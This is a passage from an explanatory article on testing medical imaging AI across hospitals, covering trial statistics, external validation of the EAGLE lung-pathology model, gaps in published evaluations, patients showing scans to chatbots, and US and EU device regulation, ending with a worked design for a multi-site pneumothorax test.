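The number of doctors matters as much as the number of patients. Arokago's *Chinese and international researchers develop AI model to enhance eye care accuracy* reports that 16 ophthalmologists at a single institution in China were each randomly assigned to EyeFM or standard care. One unusually good doctor could affect the results for about 42 patients. If the groups were the same size and every patient were independent, the 16.8-point gain would have a 95% interval of about 11 to 22 points. A correlation of only 0.05 between the results of patients who saw the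 same doctor would widen it to about 7 to 26 points.

Even a seven-point gain would be useful. The trial is good evidence that EyeFM helped doctors at that institution, but only weak evidence that it would help at hospitals with different cameras, patients or levels of expertise.

### A pathology model before and after its release

The clearest example of testing at new sites comes from a pathology model with no language component. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025) built EAGLE to predict whether a lung cancer has a mutation in the EGFR gene. Patients with the mutation need different drugs. Full genetic sequencing takes two to three weeks, and a rapid test uses up tissue from a small biopsy. EAGLE needs only a digital image of a slide that the laboratory already makes.

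Campanella and colleagues fine-tuned Prov-GigaPath, an existing foundation model, on 5,174 slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. They then tested it on slides from elsewhere. In Rakaee, Nassar and colleagues (2026), in *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction*, a separate group tested the released model on two more collections:

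| Source of slides | Sample | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Memorial Sloan Kettering, held-out slides | 1,742 slides | 0.847 |
| Mount Sinai, New York, three scanners | 241 to 294 slides per scanner | 0.870 to 0.884 |
| Sahlgrenska, Sweden | 95 slides | 0.772 |
| Technical University of Munich | 76 images from 41 patients | 0.808 |
| TCGA, a public collection | 519 slides | 0.860 |
| Dana-Farber, Boston (separate group) | 1,759 patients | 0.83 |
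| TNM-I, a European trial (separate group) | 339 patients | 0.81 |

The developers report an overall external AUC of 0.870 on 1,484 slides. That total counts most Mount Sinai slides three times, once per scanner, so one hospital system supplied more than half of it. The weakest and least certain results came from the two smallest samples, in Sweden and Germany. The later test in Boston is more informative because its sample is large and its 95% interval is narrow (0.81 to 0.85). The AUC there was only about 0.02 lower than at the original hospital.

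The developers also ran a silent trial on new patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering. EAGLE gives each slide a score, and a laboratory can skip the rapid test when the score is very low or very high. The developers chose the cut-offs using earlier samples and kept them unchanged for the 197 samples in the trial. These are the results for the strictest and the most lenient pair:

| | Rapid tests avoided | Negative results that were right | Positive results that were right |
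|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, earlier samples | 25% | 95.4% | 99.1% |
| Strict, silent trial | 18% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Lenient, earlier samples | 43% | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| Lenient, silent trial | 43% | 96.3% | 98.4% |

Fixing the cut-offs beforehand prevents researchers from choosing ones that suit the test data. The cut-offs performed well in this trial, although the strict pair avoided fewer tests than expected. All the samples came from tumours in the lung itself. EAGLE does worse on cancer that has spread elsewhere, with an AUC of about 0.75, so a laboratory couldn't rely on the trial's figures for those samples.

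Rakaee and colleagues found that EAGLE performed worse in Asian patients at Dana-Farber, which the overall results did not show. Its AUC in this group was 0.68, with an interval of 0.55 to 0.78, compared with above 0.80 in most other groups. When they compared samples with the same share of mutations, the AUC was still only 0.67 for Asian patients and 0.83 for European patients. The intervals for these two figures overlap because the samples were small, so the size of the gap is uncertain. DeepGEM, a rival model trained on Chinese patients, had an AUC of 0.52 in the Asian group, which is close to guessing, so training on patients of similar ancestry was evidently not enough to make it work at this Boston hospital.

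Rakaee and colleagues report that EAGLE could avoid up to 57% of rapid tests at Dana-Farber, with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 99%. But they used an upper cut-off of 0.95, while the developers' were all at least 0.995. The result supports the two-cut-off method, though a hospital would apparently have to choose its own cut-offs.

About 25% of all Dana-Farber patients had the mutation, compared with 63% of the Asian patients. Even if sensitivity and specificity were the same in both groups, a negative result would be right about 95% of the time overall and 78% for Asian patients. The lower AUC suggests that the real figure for Asian patients would be worse.

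### How few evaluations test these risks

Published evaluations rarely go this far. Sadanandan, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthiness Evaluation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, searched five databases for peer-reviewed studies published from January 2022 to March 2026. They found 34 that tested a medical vision-language model on at least one of eight qualities beyond simple accuracy:

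| Quality tested | Studies out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Robustness to altered inputs | 14 |
| Invented findings or statements | 9 |
| Distribution shift | 6 |
| Visual grounding (whether answers rest on the right evidence in the image) | 5 |
| Fairness between patient groups | 4 |
| Interpretability | 4 |
| Calibration | 2 |
| Safety | 2 |

Only five studies used a control to check whether the model relied on the image at all. These counts probably overstate normal practice, because the review would not have included a study that reported only accuracy. But Sadanandan and colleagues also left 29 preprints out of the main count, and much of the newest testing first appears in preprints.

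*Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examines 13 well-known models from 2020 to 2024 in detail. Human experts judged the output in four of the 13 studies, and none of the 13 reported how fast the model ran. The 13 are a selection, so these proportions don't describe the whole field.

Studies of report quality also differ in what they count as a failure. Dutta, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models in diagnostic imaging*, reviewed work up to May 2025 and found that about 22% of AI-written reports had factual errors. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* describes a test in which a panel of seven chest radiologists accepted more than 85% of reports from KARA-CXR, a purpose-built model. Both figures could be true of the same model, because a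 radiologist may accept a report that contains a minor error. Neither figure measures what happens when a busy doctor edits the draft.

### Patients who show scans to chatbots

Patients can use a general chatbot without waiting for this evidence. Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026) reports that patients have begun asking AI models to help interpret their scans. It also cites research in which patients opened nearly half of radiology reports before the doctor who ordered the scan did. This gives many patients a reason to seek an explanation elsewhere, but it doesn't measure how many upload the images themselves.

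When a chatbot explains a radiologist's written report, the diagnosis comes from the radiologist and the chatbot can only misreport it, but when it reads the scan, it makes the diagnosis itself. A patient who uploads both may think the chatbot has given a second opinion when it has mostly repeated the report, since models tended to follow the text when Restrepo and colleagues gave them an X-ray and text that disagreed.

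Companies sometimes encourage people to upload scans. In October 2024 Elon Musk invited users of his social network X to submit X-rays, MRI scans and other medical images to his company's chatbot, Grok. Chatbots can misread such images. In the first version of RadLE, Grok-4 scored 12% and GPT-5 described cysts in a normal kidney, although the test cases were much harder than most patients' scans.

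Warnings in chatbots' answers have also become much rarer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A systematic analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, gave successive models 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images, and searched the answers for statements that the model was not a doctor or could not replace one. The share of answers about images with such a statement fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025. A patient who uploads an X-ray to a model like those of 2025 therefore can't expect a warning, though the decline doesn't measure harm, because people may ignore a warning that appears under every answer.

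Doctors can use the same chatbots informally. Northwestern's system logged every draft and final report, which let Huang and colleagues look for errors afterwards. A hospital usually has no comparable record when a doctor pastes an image into a personal account, so it can't tell whether the answers are harming patients.

### What US law requires

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product, including software, is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some programs that support doctors' decisions, but not programs intended to analyse medical images. A company therefore needs the FDA's permission to sell software that finds pneumothorax on X-rays.

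The most common route, called 510(k), requires the company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The company usually doesn't need a trial showing that patients do better. The FDA reviews the product for a stated intended use, such as finding one condition on one type of scan to help a radiologist.

This also applies to products built on foundation models. In January 2026 the FDA cleared an Aidoc system that uses the company's foundation model, CARE, to move urgent abdominal CT scans up the reading queue. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Comprehensive Foundation Model AI for Abdomen CT* (2026) reports that the system covers 11 new findings and three that the agency had already cleared. Although the underlying model is broad, the clearance covers only these 14 findings and is not evidence that the model can detect others.

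According to AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures new FDA clearance for CT triage system*, Aidoc reports a mean sensitivity of 97% and mean specificity of 98% across the 11 new findings. A hospital would also want to know the lowest sensitivity for any of these findings and the results at each test site.

The federal regulation for radiology triage software comes fairly close to requiring a test of distribution shift. It requires a testing plan set in advance and enough cases from important subgroups to estimate performance in each with a confidence interval. Some of these subgroups are defined by how hospitals acquire the images. But the regulation sets no minimum number of hospitals, so two products can be cleared with very different amounts of external evidence.

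A company normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks each might bring. The company can then make those changes without a new application. This suits software that is updated often, but the test data need to represent the hospitals that will receive the update, because a new version can do worse on a task the old one passed.

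After a product goes on sale, its maker must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that may involve it. This system depends on someone connecting the harm to the software. If sensitivity slowly falls from 90% to 80% after a hospital replaces its scanners, each extra missed case looks like an ordinary miss, so the problem may go unreported.

Hospitals can look for such changes by comparing the software's results with radiologists' readings. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) describes a Northwell Health study of another Aidoc tool, which looks for blood clots in the lungs. Over 18 months and 32,501 scans, the tool agreed with radiologists 97.8% of the time. Agreement was 98.18% for negative scans and 93.75% for positive ones, so about 91% of the scans must have been negative. A program that always answered "no clot"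 would therefore have agreed with radiologists about 91% of the time. The rate for positive scans is more useful than the overall rate, and a hospital could track it every month and for each scanner.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the manufacturer's stated purpose. Software that provides information for diagnosis generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale. The manufacturer must supply a clinical evaluation, monitor the product in use and have significant changes assessed.

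The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. These duties cover risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after sale. Training and test data must also reflect the setting where the system will be used, including its geography, as far as the intended purpose requires. In principle, a developer that trained a model only on American X-rays would need to justify selling it to hospitals in Poland. As in the US, a developer can describe planned changes in advance so that they don't trigger a completely new assessment.

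These extra duties don't apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that existing EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices. Meanwhile, image-reading software has to meet the Medical Device Regulation.

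### How a general chatbot can fall outside these rules

Both systems regulate a product according to its intended purpose, so the same model can be a medical device in one product but not in another. An assistant sold for writing, coding and answering questions is generally not a medical device if its terms tell users not to rely on it for diagnosis. A start-up that puts the same model into an app advertised for reading X-rays is selling a medical device and has to supply the required evidence.

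A good argument for this approach is that a general chatbot has almost unlimited possible uses, and no company could validate it for every disease and type of scan. Regulating by possible use would also cover search engines and ordinary cameras. The objection is that the risk to patients depends on how they use the chatbot. If many people upload scans and the chatbot gives fluent diagnoses, a line in the terms of service does little to protect them.

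The FDA can look beyond those terms and treat advertising and statements by company representatives as evidence of intended use. A public invitation to submit X-rays for analysis is at least relevant. EU law looks mainly at the label, the instructions and the manufacturer's promotional claims. The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, but these don't require a developer to measure diagnostic accuracy on scans. A widely used chatbot may therefore face less scrutiny of its X-ray reading than a specialised product that few hospitals have bought.

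### An adequate test at new hospitals

TranSpread's summary of the Chinese review recommends giving models limited tasks that doctors can check, with clear indications and prohibited uses. A narrow task also makes a proper shift test possible. Suppose a hospital group wants to know whether software can find pneumothorax on chest X-rays at hospitals that supplied none of its training data. An adequate test would have these steps:

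1. State the intended patients, the cut-off for a positive result and the lowest acceptable sensitivity. In this example, the bottom of each hospital's 95% interval must be above 80%.
2. Name four hospitals in advance, and have the developer confirm that none of them supplied training images.
3. Fix the model version, the prompt and the way the software prepares the images.
4. Run the software silently on every eligible patient in order of arrival, until each hospital has 100 patients with the disease.
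5. Have doctors who haven't seen the software's answers decide who has the disease, using the same standard everywhere.
6. Report sensitivity and specificity for each hospital with their intervals. Count refusals and technical failures separately, and also report sensitivity with them counted as missed cases.

If the software finds 90 of 100 diseased patients at one hospital, the 95% interval is

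90% ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 90% ± 5.9 points

or about 84% to 96%. The hospital passes, but the true sensitivity there could still be several points lower than it appears. These are invented results for all four hospitals:

| Hospital | Diseased patients found | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 of 100 | 92% | 87–97% |
| B | 90 of 100 | 90% | 84–96% |
| C | 91 of 100 | 91% | 85–97% |
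| D | 74 of 100 | 74% | 65–83% |
| All four | 347 of 400 | 87% | 83–90% |

The pooled result passes easily, although the software misses about a quarter of the cases at hospital D. Reporting only the total would hide the failure the test was supposed to find. The next step would be to check D's scanners, patients and diagnostic standards, since each possible cause needs a different remedy.

Requiring the software to pass at every hospital can also reject good software by chance. With 100 diseased patients, a hospital passes if the software finds at least 87 of them. If the true sensitivity is 90% everywhere, each hospital has about an 88% chance of passing, but the chance that all four pass is only about 59%. With 200 diseased patients at each hospital, the chance that all four pass rises to about 96%. Researchers should therefore choose the sample size and the passing rule together, before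 they see any results.

Finding enough patients with the disease is the main practical difficulty. If 3% of eligible patients have it, a hospital needs about 3,300 consecutive patients to find 100 cases. For the urgent, unexpected pneumothorax in the Northwestern study, it would need nearly 300,000 X-rays. A smaller study can include every patient with the disease over a longer period and a random sample of the others. This gives a fair estimate of sensitivity and specificity, but researchers must use the true disease rate to recalculate the share of positive results that are correct.

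How researchers confirm the diagnosis can also affect which patients are included in the test. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) included emergency patients who had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. CT shows many things that an X-ray misses, so it is a strong check on the diagnosis. But doctors tend to order a CT for sicker or more puzzling patients, and software may perform differently on other patients.

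A general chatbot could go through the same test, but the third step would be difficult. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues warn that applications built on another company's model are vulnerable because that company may change the model without notice or withdraw it. If the provider changed the model halfway through the test, the results would come from two versions, and a hospital might not be able to buy either.

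Software that passes a silent test still needs a trial in which doctors see its output. A doctor might dismiss a correct alert, or trust a false one and give a healthy patient a chest drain. The trial could randomly assign shifts to use the software or not, then compare missed cases, unnecessary treatments and how long patients wait for care. It would need many shifts and several hospitals, because otherwise one unusual doctor or department could account for much of the difference.
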